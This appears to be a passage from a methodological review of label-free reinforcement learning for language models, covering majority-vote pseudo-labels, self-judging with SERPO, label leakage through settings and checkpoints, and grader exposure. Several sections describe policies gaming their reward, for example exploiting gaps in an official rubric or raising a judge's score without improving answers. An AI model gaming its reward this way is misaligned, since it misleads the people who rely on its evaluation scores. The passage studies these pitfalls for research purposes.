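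Agreement between the judges rules out errors that only the training judge makes. It supports a stronger conclusion only if the second judge would have noticed a failure, which a developer can test by damaging some responses on purpose. Fetanat added an extra bracket to between about 10% and 60% of the untrained model's programs, and the 72B judge's score over 32 attempts changed by at most 0.24 points. A stable score from that judge is therefore not evidence that the programs still run. For open-ended tasks, a developer could run the same test with bad outputs from a policy trained for too long.

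Another judge reading the same text is usually less useful than a check that uses different information, such as a reference answer, a syntax check or a person who reads the outputs. Liu and colleagues had gold scores on 1,000 test prompts and GPT-4.1's verdicts on 250 creative-writing prompts. Both suggested that the policy was excellent, but reading about 100 of its outputs was enough to show that it was useless.

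## What counts as label-free

Reference answers made the judges in the mathematics experiments far more reliable, but some researchers adapt models without them and call their methods label-free. Adaptation is *label-free* if it receives no reference answers, official rubrics, or human or external evaluations for the target task, and *label-using* if it receives any of these. The definition is hard to apply because information about the right answers can also come from a judge's training data, a test file or a developer's decision about when to stop.

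### Voting instead of labels

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses a vote in place of the missing correct answer. The policy answers each test question 64 times. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as a *pseudo-label*. A response receives a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the policy using 32 of the responses. The updated policy produces the answers for the next vote, so the pseudo-labels can change during training.

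The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 problems. On the science questions of GPQA, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 and the policy responds eight times. The table shows three possible votes.

| Answers | Winner | Correct rewards | Effect on accuracy |
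|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 9, 9, 15 | 12 (right) | 8 of 8 | +0.48 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 12, 12, 12, 15 | 9 (wrong) | 1 of 8 | −0.38 |
| 9, 9, 12, 4, 7, 15, 20, 31 | 9 (wrong) | 5 of 8 | −0.07 |

When 12 wins with five votes, each correct response has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29, the same values that grading against the correct answer would give. When 9 wins with four votes, each 9 has an advantage of +1 and each correct response −1. Training then makes 9 more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote in every round.

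The last column uses a formula from Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*. If $r$ is the reward and $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Std}(r)}$$

This describes an idealised update that treats each question separately, whereas real training changes weights that all questions share.

Zuo and colleagues noticed that a wrong pseudo-label still correctly gives most wrong answers a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially found the right answer to only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The 92% figure makes the method look safer than it is, because when the pseudo-label is wrong, every response that training reinforces is also wrong, and the lucky hits only suppress other wrong answers. A better explanation for the method's success,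 suggested by the formula, is that a scattered vote does little harm, so gains on questions with a correct majority can outweigh the losses.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each MATH-500 question and found that frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers that appeared moderately often were a major source of false rewards.

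More votes help only if the policy's most likely answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the policy is right 40% of the time. A majority vote over nine responses is then wrong 73% of the time, and a vote over 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error from sampling too few responses shrinks exponentially as votes are added, while the error from a wrong overall preference does not shrink. Nobody can generally detect the second error without outside information, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for the right answer.

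### Training on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning uses transductive evaluation, so the policy trains on the same questions it is later scored on. It still counts as label-free because training never uses the answers. If someone swapped the answer key for another one before adaptation began, the votes, rewards and final weights would all stay the same, whereas a policy trained on the answers would change.

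Zuo and colleagues also trained a policy on the MATH-500 answers, as a ceiling for their method. The policy trained on votes performed almost as well. This shows that the vote can be a good reward when the model already solves many of the problems, but it doesn't mean that the answer key was used to produce the vote.

An unlabelled prompt can still contain part of the answer, as when a multiple-choice question lists the correct option among a few others. TTRV, a version of the method for models that read images, rewards each answer by how often the model gives it. It had worked well when the prompt listed four possible labels. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki removed the options and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the object without them. On five of six image collections, the model was less accurate after TTRV than it had been before. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, accuracy fell from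 26.2% to 16.2%.

Prompts also give a model information about the kind of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on strings of random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

A transductive score is appropriate when someone wants the best results on a fixed batch of work, such as a backlog of documents. It is misleading when compared with the scores of models that never trained on the questions. Some of the improvement carries over, since policies that Zuo and colleagues adapted to one benchmark also improved on the others. In SERPO, Wang and colleagues report results on both the adaptation prompts and separate ones.

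### A frozen copy of the model as judge

Open-ended responses rarely match word for word, so majority voting doesn't work on them. A frozen copy of the starting model can judge them instead, as in SERPO. This is arguably label-free because the copy contains no information that the deployed model didn't already have, and its verdicts don't depend on the answer key.

It seems fair to call adaptation with a frozen copy label-free and to report benchmark contamination separately. The objection is that the model may have been trained on the benchmark before deployment. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has memorized so many questions may also have memorized the answers. But the policy has memorized the same material, so contamination is a reason to distrust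 the benchmark for that model whichever grader is used.

A model's judgments of its own work can be useful without being very accurate. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles and used those judgments as rewards. The accuracy of the rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered to just above 50%, while the share of puzzles the models actually solved kept rising. However, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of the two checking prompts tested, and a developer without labels would have had trouble knowing which one to use.

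### A stronger outside judge

A stronger outside judge can also work without reference answers, so changing the answer key would not change its verdicts. Another argument for calling such a judge label-free is that a company could pay for the same judge after deployment, when no labels exist.

A strong judge may know the answers even without being given them. If it can solve 95% of the questions, it can mark responses by comparing them with its own solutions, and its verdicts are then labels with a 5% error rate. These verdicts count as external evaluations, so the adaptation uses labels and should be called "reference-free" rather than "label-free". SERPO's rules exclude stronger judges for this reason.

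How much an outside judge adds depends more on the task than on the judge's size. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used JEV-27B-VL, a model about four times as large as their policy, to choose among 32 of the policy's answers. On PixMo-Count, a test of counting objects in photographs, the judge reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 61.0% for a simple vote. On a set of clip art, even the judge's best variant scored 70.7%, below the vote's 73.7%. Comparing a judge with a simple vote on a labelled sample would show how much knowledge the judge brought to the adaptation.

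### A judge trained on labels from other datasets

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's own method, judge-guided test-time reinforcement learning, is harder to classify. Their judge is a small add-on to the policy's starting model. It learned from labelled examples to say whether a proposed answer fits an image and a question. It is then frozen, and its score joins the vote in the reward. If $f(x)$ is the share of responses that give answer $x$ and $s(x)$ is the logarithm of the judge's odds that $x$ is correct, the reward is proportional to

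$$e^{s(x)} f(x)^w$$

where $w$ sets the weight of the vote.

For one photograph of a hummingbird, the model answered "bird" in 21 of 32 responses and "hummingbird" in 4. With $w = 1$, "hummingbird" earns more reward than "bird" if the judge's odds for "hummingbird" are more than 5.25 (21/4) times its odds for "bird". The judge's odds met this condition, and after adaptation the model answered "hummingbird" in all 32 responses, whereas under TTRV it answered "bird" in all 32.

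The labels came from 32,000 ImageNet photographs and, for the judge of visual questions, from up to 2,000 questions in each of 15 datasets. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also used labels from these sources to choose $w$ and to decide which version of the judge to keep. They used no labels for the images or questions in the adaptation and test sets, and the two sets shared no images.

The method's results on four question-answering benchmarks absent from the judge's training data support their case. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it beat the best alternative on these by 2.9 to 20.3 points. But for the other four benchmarks, the judge had learned from each benchmark's own labeled training questions. From those labels, it can learn the annotators' conventions and what kind of answer they accept, even though the test questions are new.

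Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also fine-tuned the policy directly on the source labels, which shows how much those labels can achieve without any test-time training.

| Target | Benchmark's own labels in the source data? | Starting model | Fine-tuned on source labels | Judge-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | No | 40.4% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| OCR-VQA (book covers) | Yes | 52.1% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
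| VizWiz (photos by blind people) | No | 26.3% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| PixMo-Count | No | 62.5% | 61.2% | 66.8% |

The labels alone produced all of the gain on OCR-VQA, a little over half on ImageNet-R, and none on PixMo-Count. Each figure comes from a single training run. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki state that their method uses labels, unlike the voting methods. "No target labels" is a fair description for the benchmarks outside the judge's training data, but not for OCR-VQA, where the method uses labels.

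### Public tests that come with a task

Programming tasks often include a few public example tests. Nie and colleagues let their system run these during adaptation and kept the hidden tests for grading. He and colleagues go further and count unit tests, proof checkers and simulators as unsupervised rewards, because nobody has to label each response. They also point out that a compiler doesn't become a weaker checker as the policy improves.

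There is a case for counting a public test as label-free, because it is part of the task and anyone who used the model on that task would have it too. However, somebody who knew the right answer wrote the test, and a test that requires a function to return 9 when given 3 is a label for that input.

One way to tell whether a check is label-free is to ask whether it would have to change if the answer key changed. A compiler or proof checker applies general rules, so it would give the same verdicts under any key. A unit test with an expected output would have to change. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* counts as label-free because it runs code to check the answers that receive votes. Training on example tests is better called training on partial labels, and the result is more informative if the hidden tests cover different inputs. If the example tests are also used for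 grading, the policy is training on the answer key.

### Settings and stopping points

Labels can also enter when a developer tries several settings and keeps the most accurate one. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) examined methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. On one standard image benchmark, many papers trained on 1,000 labels but used about 7,000 more to choose settings. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined ways of adapting a classifier to a new kind of image without new labels. Choosing the settings without labels lowered accuracy by far more than the difference between one method and another.

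*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) found the same problem in language models. Researchers who claimed to need only a few examples had used many others to choose their prompts. Without the extra examples, the selection rules that Perez and colleagues tested did only slightly better than random choice. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found it extremely difficult to choose good settings for models that adapt during testing.

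Recent label-free methods also have settings that someone had to choose. Zuo and colleagues trained for 10 rounds on MATH-500, 30 on the AMC competition problems and 80 on AIME 2024. They also used a higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, for some models than for others. With an unsuitable temperature or batch size, training on AIME 2024 failed. In *AQA-TTRL*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions about audio recordings. They call reporting accuracy at a fixed step a "label-free protocol", but the step is 100 for smaller datasets and 500 for larger ones. They also tried three ways of weighting the vote and kept the best-performing one, which they could identify only from labelled results.

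Such choices have a reasonable defence. The size of a dataset is visible without labels, and so was a warning sign in Zuo and colleagues' failed runs, where the responses stayed unusually varied throughout. The choices also leak very little information. By Dwork and colleagues' method of counting, a choice among three weightings leaks at most 1.6 bits.

The weakness of this defence is that label-free training often collapses, so a few bits of information can decide whether there is any gain to report. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model did as well as one trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five label-free rewards, and nearly every combination eventually declined. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Without labels,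 a developer has to guess when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In their study of majority votes, Wang and colleagues avoid this advantage by giving every method the same fixed budget on a benchmark and reporting the last checkpoint. Of their 120 runs, which cover four methods, five models and six benchmarks, 19 collapsed before the end, including 11 of the 30 that rewarded the model's confidence instead of a vote. Some others finished far below where they started. With majority voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on one set of mathematics questions. Reporting the best checkpoint of each run would have hidden most of this damage.

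Small test sets may be safer, but they don't always prevent collapse. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. They conclude that test-time training is a safe use of these methods. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting collapsed for two of five models on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions.

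He and colleagues also propose using the time until collapse to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary reinforcement learning. Although the training is label-free, calculating this measure requires the true answers, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards agree with the true ones. They nonetheless present the measure as not needing those answers.

### Improvement from random rewards

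A label-free method can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to its reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards, using problems separate from MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
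| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Compared with the starting model, the majority vote looks excellent. Compared with a coin toss, it adds less than 6 points.

According to Shao and colleagues, GRPO's cap on the size of each update can strengthen habits that a model already has, even when the reward contains no information. This model had a habit of reasoning by writing code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, these responses were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%. At those rates, even a complete switch to code would add only 11.5 points, so this habit can't be the whole explanation.

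Gupta and Joshi describe two rival explanations and consider the question open. The first is contamination, which would mean that the model learned the labels long before adaptation and training only brought them out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this, since random and incorrect rewards gave no stable gain on newly built problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the memorised answers to particular layers of the network. The second is that strong models improve under almost any reward, and some models outside the Qwen family have also done so.

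Contamination probably doesn't explain all the gains from voting. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, majority voting raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 6.1% to 17.4% on AIME 2025, which is newer than the Qwen2.5 models. That gain is between three and four questions out of 30, from one run. But He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which the majority was almost always wrong, and accuracy still improved on two other benchmarks, which can't have been due to correct pseudo-labels.

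Results also depend on the model. When Shao and colleagues repeated test-time reinforcement learning on ten models, it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. Zuo and colleagues did find gains outside the Qwen family, including a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Gains can also look large because the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores for the same starting models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were significantly too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the properly measured starting model. Better prompts, suitable sampling settings and more careful answer extraction would have achieved as much without training.

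Zuo and colleagues' results may show the same problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing to finish or present its answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to end its responses.

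A label-free result is more convincing if the developer also reports a run with random rewards, a carefully measured starting score, and results from more than one model family.

### A scale of access

Classifying methods only as label-free or not hides most of these differences, so the scale below orders them by how close the information they use is to the test answers.

| Level | Information that adaptation or tuning receives | Example |
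|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing from the target task | The starting model |
| 1 | Unlabelled prompts and the model's own responses | Majority voting with settings fixed in advance |
| 2 | General checks, such as a compiler or proof checker | Running code to check a popular answer |
| 3 | Labels from other datasets | Judge-guided training on VizWiz |
| 4 | A stronger model's verdicts, or example tests supplied with the task | An outside judge without reference answers |
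| 5 | Labels for other questions in the same benchmark | Judge-guided training on OCR-VQA |
| 6 | Scores on the test questions, used to choose settings or a stopping point | Keeping the best of three weightings |
| 7 | Answers, official rubrics or the reporting grader's verdicts for the test questions, used as the reward | Zuo and colleagues' ceiling run on MATH-500 |

Levels 0 to 2 are label-free, and levels 4 to 7 are label-using. Level 3 is label-free only if the other datasets are for different tasks, so a developer should name them. A method belongs at the highest level that any part of its development reached. Majority voting is at level 1 if the developer fixed its temperature and number of rounds beforehand, and at level 6 if the developer used accuracy on the test questions to choose them.

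The levels describe what kind of information was used, not how much. Choosing among three weightings by their test scores is at level 6, but it may inflate a result less than using thousands of labels at level 5. Developers should therefore also report how many labels they used and how many settings they compared.

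## What a result means when an external judge or official rubric was exposed

Wang and colleagues compared SERPO, which trains without labels using only the test prompts and the model's own responses, with a run that had access to the official rubric. The second run trains on the same prompts, but a larger model judges the responses using that rubric. The gap between the two results is hard to explain because the runs differ in several ways at once.

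### How SERPO builds its reward

SERPO's rubric writer and judge are both frozen copies of the starting model. For each prompt, the rubric writer first drafts about five criteria without seeing any responses. Each time training returns to that prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the judge checks them against one criterion at a time. The judge writes out its reasoning before answering true or false. The score is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false", so a response that passes earns less when the judge is less certain.

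SERPO then picks a good, a normal and a bad response, with scores $s_G$, $s_N$ and $s_B$, that make this product as large as possible:

$$(s_G - s_N)(s_N - s_B)(s_G - s_B)$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.128, while 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.056, so the rule favours three clearly separated levels. SERPO keeps the nine responses picked over the last three visits. On every third visit, the rubric writer compares them and proposes up to five new criteria that explain the differences. In one HealthBench conversation, a user in the third trimester of pregnancy has headaches that won't go away. The good and normal responses both suggested contacting a clinician, but only the good one said to do so the same day, so SERPO made its criterion about urgency more specific.

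The weight of each criterion depends on how well it separates the stored responses:

$$4\,\mathrm{Var}(z)\times\max\left(0,\ \frac{C-D}{C+D+T}\right)$$

$z$ is the criterion's score for each stored response. $C$, $D$ and $T$ count the pairs from different levels that the criterion ranks in the stored order, in the opposite order, or as a tie. Nine responses make 27 such pairs. If a criterion agrees on 20, disagrees on 4 and ties on 3, the second factor is 16/27, or 0.59. SERPO deletes any criterion that stays in the weakest quarter for three rounds in a row. The GRPO reward is a weighted average of the criterion scores, after some rescaling.

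Nothing outside this loop can correct its errors. The stored order comes from the frozen judge and the current rubric, so a criterion that contradicts the order gets almost no weight, even if it is right. If the judge starts out preferring reassuring answers, a criterion against false reassurance will look bad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics and judgments may inherit the model's biases.

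Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.1 and the official rubrics only for reporting, and say that the resulting scores never affect rewards, the choice of prompts, early stopping or the choice of checkpoint. Their knowledge of the benchmarks could still have had some influence through the separate instructions they wrote for the rubric writer on each benchmark. The instructions for ResearchQA ask for criteria about comparisons, mechanisms and citations. These instructions contain no answers, but anyone who has read the official rubrics would find it hard to write instructions that aren't influenced by them.

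### How much of the exposed run's gain SERPO recovered

The comparison run uses SERPO's training procedure and also lasts 30 epochs (passes through the prompts). Qwen3.6-27B judges the responses with the official rubric, and Wang and colleagues mark the run as not label-free. It is a *privileged reference*, a run that deliberately receives information the label-free methods don't get. GPT-5.1 graded all the results below. The HealthBench results come from a subset of 500 conversations.

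| Policy and benchmark | Start | SERPO | Exposed run | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | 32.30 | 49.83 | 56.14 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | 57.29 | 77.60 | 82.73 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HealthBench | 44.68 | 65.31 | 68.41 | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ResearchQA | 68.62 | 83.18 | 90.21 | 67% |

The last column divides SERPO's gain by the exposed run's gain. For Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, this is

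$$\frac{49.83-32.30}{56.14-32.30} = \frac{17.53}{23.84} \approx 0.74$$

The recovered share is a good way to compare label-free methods with one another. Wang and colleagues also tried two kinds of majority voting on the same prompts. Voting on each response's main recommendation recovered 8% of the exposed run's gain, and voting on individual claims recovered 48%.

The exposed run is an option only for someone who has an official rubric for every prompt, so the share doesn't rank SERPO against it. The share also depends on the exposed run's score, so 74% doesn't mean that SERPO achieved 74% of the possible improvement. With the same SERPO result, the share would have been 89% if the exposed run had reached only 52, and 54% if it had reached 65.

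The share also depends on treating both gains as real. The exposed run trained on the same criteria that GPT-5.1 later applied, so more of its gain may come from exploiting gaps in the rubric. If 5 of its 23.84 points were inflation and none of SERPO's were, the share would be 93%. The exposed Qwen3-4B policy also wrote 32% more tokens than SERPO's, and ResearchQA's coverage score doesn't penalize padding.

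Wang and colleagues trained SERPO for 15 more epochs on HealthBench, which raised its score by a further 3.6% in relative terms. They extrapolate linearly from the last five epochs and project that SERPO would match the exposed run at epoch 99. This projection is weak evidence because label-free training often collapses when it continues for long. The exposed run also stopped at epoch 30, so the two runs would no longer have had equal budgets.

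### The transfer results

The exposed run did better on the prompts used for training, but SERPO did better on four other benchmarks. The policies trained on HealthBench were evaluated on two medical benchmarks, and those trained on ResearchQA were evaluated on two science benchmarks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three evaluations.

| Policy | Test | SERPO | Exposed run | SERPO's lead |
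|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MedQA | 54.73 ± 0.70 | 53.62 ± 0.54 | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | LLMEval-Med | 62.50 ± 0.92 | 60.18 ± 0.80 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 59.09 ± 0.75 | 57.32 ± 0.73 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | RaR-Science | 68.12 ± 0.75 | 67.32 ± 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MedQA | 71.32 ± 0.65 | 70.38 ± 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LLMEval-Med | 74.18 ± 0.82 | 72.86 ± 0.63 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPQA-Diamond | 72.22 ± 0.63 | 69.65 ± 0.65 | 2.57 |
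| Qwen3.5-9B | RaR-Science | 79.93 ± 0.64 | 78.43 ± 0.68 | 1.50 |

SERPO led in all eight comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. MedQA and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests that need no judge, so a judge's errors can't explain SERPO's four leads on those tests. SERPO also improved on the starting model in every case, but by only 2.6 points on average, compared with 15 to 21 points on the prompts it trained on.

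The table shows how much scores varied when the same trained policy was evaluated three times with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training. Evaluation noise gives each lead a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, so most of the leads are probably real differences between these particular policies, but training again with another seed could change them. In Fetanat's mathematics experiments, a new seed changed the gain by up to 4 points, more than any lead in the table.

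The eight comparisons also involve only four pairs of trained policies, because each policy was evaluated on two tests. If a coin toss decided which policy in each pair transferred better, SERPO would win all four about one time in 16. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) handles this kind of comparison better. For its main results on Qwen3-4B, it repeats the whole adaptation three times with each method and reports the variation between the resulting policies.

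Wang and colleagues conclude that criteria a model develops for itself transfer more broadly, while official rubrics favour the benchmark they belong to. They are more cautious in an appendix, where they say the smaller margins support a trend but not an advantage in every case. Even if the trend is real, this experiment doesn't establish their explanation for it.

### Several changes at once

The exposed run uses a larger judge model than SERPO does, and its rubric is official and stays fixed throughout training. Any of these three differences could have raised the HealthBench score or weakened transfer. The reward formula also differs, because the exposed run has no stored responses to use for weighting and rescaling the criteria.

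Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests how much the fixed rubric matters. When they stopped SERPO from rewriting its rubrics, Qwen3-4B scored 43.54 on HealthBench instead of 49.83. That 6.29-point loss is almost the same size as the exposed run's 6.31-point lead over SERPO. With both rubrics fixed, the exposed run leads by 12.60 points, and the recovered share falls from 74% to 47%.

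The same experiment counts against the explanation for transfer. With a fixed self-generated rubric, the policy scored 63.56 on LLMEval-Med, higher than both SERPO and the exposed run. On MedQA it scored 53.47, about the same as the exposed run. Rewriting the rubric may have helped on MedQA, but it can't explain SERPO's lead over the exposed run on LLMEval-Med.

GPT-5.1 supplied no reward in any of these runs, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a policy trains on its reporting judge. Only the reporting judge's criteria were exposed. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) has a similar arrangement. Its GRPO runs use GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and GPT-5.4 as the reporting judge, and both apply the same scoring formula to a rubric written for each prompt.

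### The missing two-by-two design

A researcher could separate the judge's effect from the rubric's by training with each combination of the two. The table shows the existing HealthBench scores for Qwen3-4B, all with the rubric fixed.

| Training judge | Self-generated rubric | Official rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the policy | 43.54 | Not run |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not run | 56.14 |

The two missing scores would show where the 12.60 points come from.

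| Official rubric, frozen copy as judge | Self-generated rubric, Qwen3.6-27B as judge | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 56 | Near 44 | The official criteria produce the advantage |
| Near 44 | Near 56 | The stronger judge produces it, so hiding the official rubric would cost little |
| Near 50 | Near 50 | Each contributes about half |
| Near 44 | Near 44 | Each helps only in combination with the other, perhaps because a small judge misapplies the physicians' criteria |
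| Near 56 | Near 56 | Either one is enough |

The first outcome would be the hardest to interpret. The policy might have learned better medicine from the official criteria, as supporters of open training expect, or it might have learned to exploit whatever the rubric omits. Either would raise GPT-5.1's score, so someone would also have to grade the responses without the rubric to tell which had happened. If the stronger judge produced the advantage, it would be unclear how much of its medical knowledge had passed to the policy.

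Running the transfer tests on all four policies would also show whether the official rubric narrows what a policy learns. If it does, the two policies trained with that rubric should transfer worse than the other two. A fifth run, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and a self-generated rubric that keeps changing, would show whether rewriting the rubric still helps when the judge is strong.

Compute is not much of an obstacle. Training Qwen3-4B for 30 epochs took about 80 GPU-hours, so three runs of each of the four combinations would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours, plus the extra compute for the larger judge.

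Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, ran three of the four combinations in a similar comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B to play a crafting game in which it splits a task into subtasks and writes a rubric for each. A program checks whether the whole task succeeded. No official rubric exists for these subtasks, so they compared the policy's rubrics with rubrics from Kimi, a much stronger model.

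| Rubric writer | Judge | Success on all tasks | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Kimi | Policy | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.1% | 77.5% |

The middle row suggests that Kimi's rubrics lowered success on hard tasks by 5 points when the policy applied them, and that switching to Kimi as the judge then raised it by 9. Comparing only the first and last rows would suggest just a 4-point gain from outside help. The figures are averages over three seeds, and success rates on hard tasks varied by 2 to 3 points between seeds. The table doesn't include Kimi judging with the policy's rubrics, which would show whether the stronger judge needs its own rubrics.

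Official rubrics may matter more than Kimi's did. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges which of two responses people had preferred, using 1,147 pairs chosen to be difficult. The judges picked the preferred response 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written rubrics. This suggests that the official rubric accounts for much of the exposed run's advantage, but *RubricBench* tested judging, not training.

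The choice of judge also matters in training. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rubric rewards from five judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. The SERPO experiment therefore can't settle the question by assuming that either factor is negligible.

Testing exposure to the reporting judge would require another run in which GPT-5.1 supplies the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) includes such a run, with Gemini 3 Flash as both training judge and reporting grader. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039, from 0.756 to 0.795. With GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, it rose by only 0.023. But GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated responses, so the difference could come from the responses rather than the judge, as *Autorubric* acknowledges. Having both judges grade the same saved responses would have avoided this problem.

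### Scores chosen with the reporting grader

Wang and colleagues' longest experiment shows how much a score can rise when the same grader is used to choose the checkpoint and report the result. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench for 30 epochs, then on ResearchQA for 30 more. They report scores at fixed checkpoints and the "stage best", the highest score on each benchmark during each half. For the second half, the table compares SERPO with voting on claims.

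| Method | Benchmark | At epoch 60 | Stage best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERPO | HealthBench | 51.35 | 51.68 | 0.33 |
| SERPO | ResearchQA | 75.80 | 75.86 | 0.06 |
| Voting on claims | HealthBench | 41.64 | 47.82 | 6.18 |
| Voting on claims | ResearchQA | 63.75 | 69.92 | 6.17 |

Choosing the best checkpoint hardly changes SERPO's scores but adds about 6 points to the voting method's. Reporting only the best checkpoint would give voting a HealthBench gain of 15.5 points, although the final policy gained 9.3. That difference is too large to be evaluation noise alone, so the policy probably was better for a time, as judged by GPT-5.1. However, the best scores on the two benchmarks may come from different checkpoints, in which case no single policy achieved both.

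Wang and colleagues argue that checkpoint selection can't be the source of SERPO's gain, because the gain also appears at fixed checkpoints. They are right, and SERPO's lead over voting is larger at the fixed checkpoints than at the selected ones.

The fixed scores at epoch 30 raise a smaller problem. SERPO's HealthBench score there is 48.51, but the main results give 49.83 for the same epoch, almost the same as the stage best of 49.85. Wang and colleagues explain that the lower score comes from a separate evaluation at the switch to ResearchQA. The 1.3-point difference is close to the usual variation between evaluations, so it isn't evidence of selection. But using 48.51 would reduce the recovered share from 74% to 68%, which shows how uncertain that share is.

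### What each kind of exposure permits

Which claims a score supports depends on what the adaptation process received. If a run had several kinds of exposure, the limits for each kind apply.

| What adaptation or selection used | What a higher score supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled test prompts, as in SERPO | The method improves results on a known set of prompts without labels, according to this grader | Results on other prompts |
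| An outside judge with self-generated criteria | The judge and the training method together improve results | Whether the model could have improved without the judge's knowledge |
| Official rubrics for other prompts | The policy has learned to meet criteria of this kind on new prompts | Whether answers improved in ways the rubrics don't cover |
| Official rubrics for the test prompts, with a different judge, as in the exposed run | Training can fit the policy this closely to these criteria | Results on new prompts, and overall quality |
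| The reporting judge, on other prompts, as in *Autorubric* | The policy has learned to satisfy this judge | Whether people or an unrelated judge would see the same improvement |
| The reporting judge and official rubrics for the test prompts | The training procedure can raise its own target | Whether the responses are any better |
| Reporting scores, to choose a checkpoint | Training produced a policy this good at some point, according to this grader | Whether anyone could have found it without the grader |

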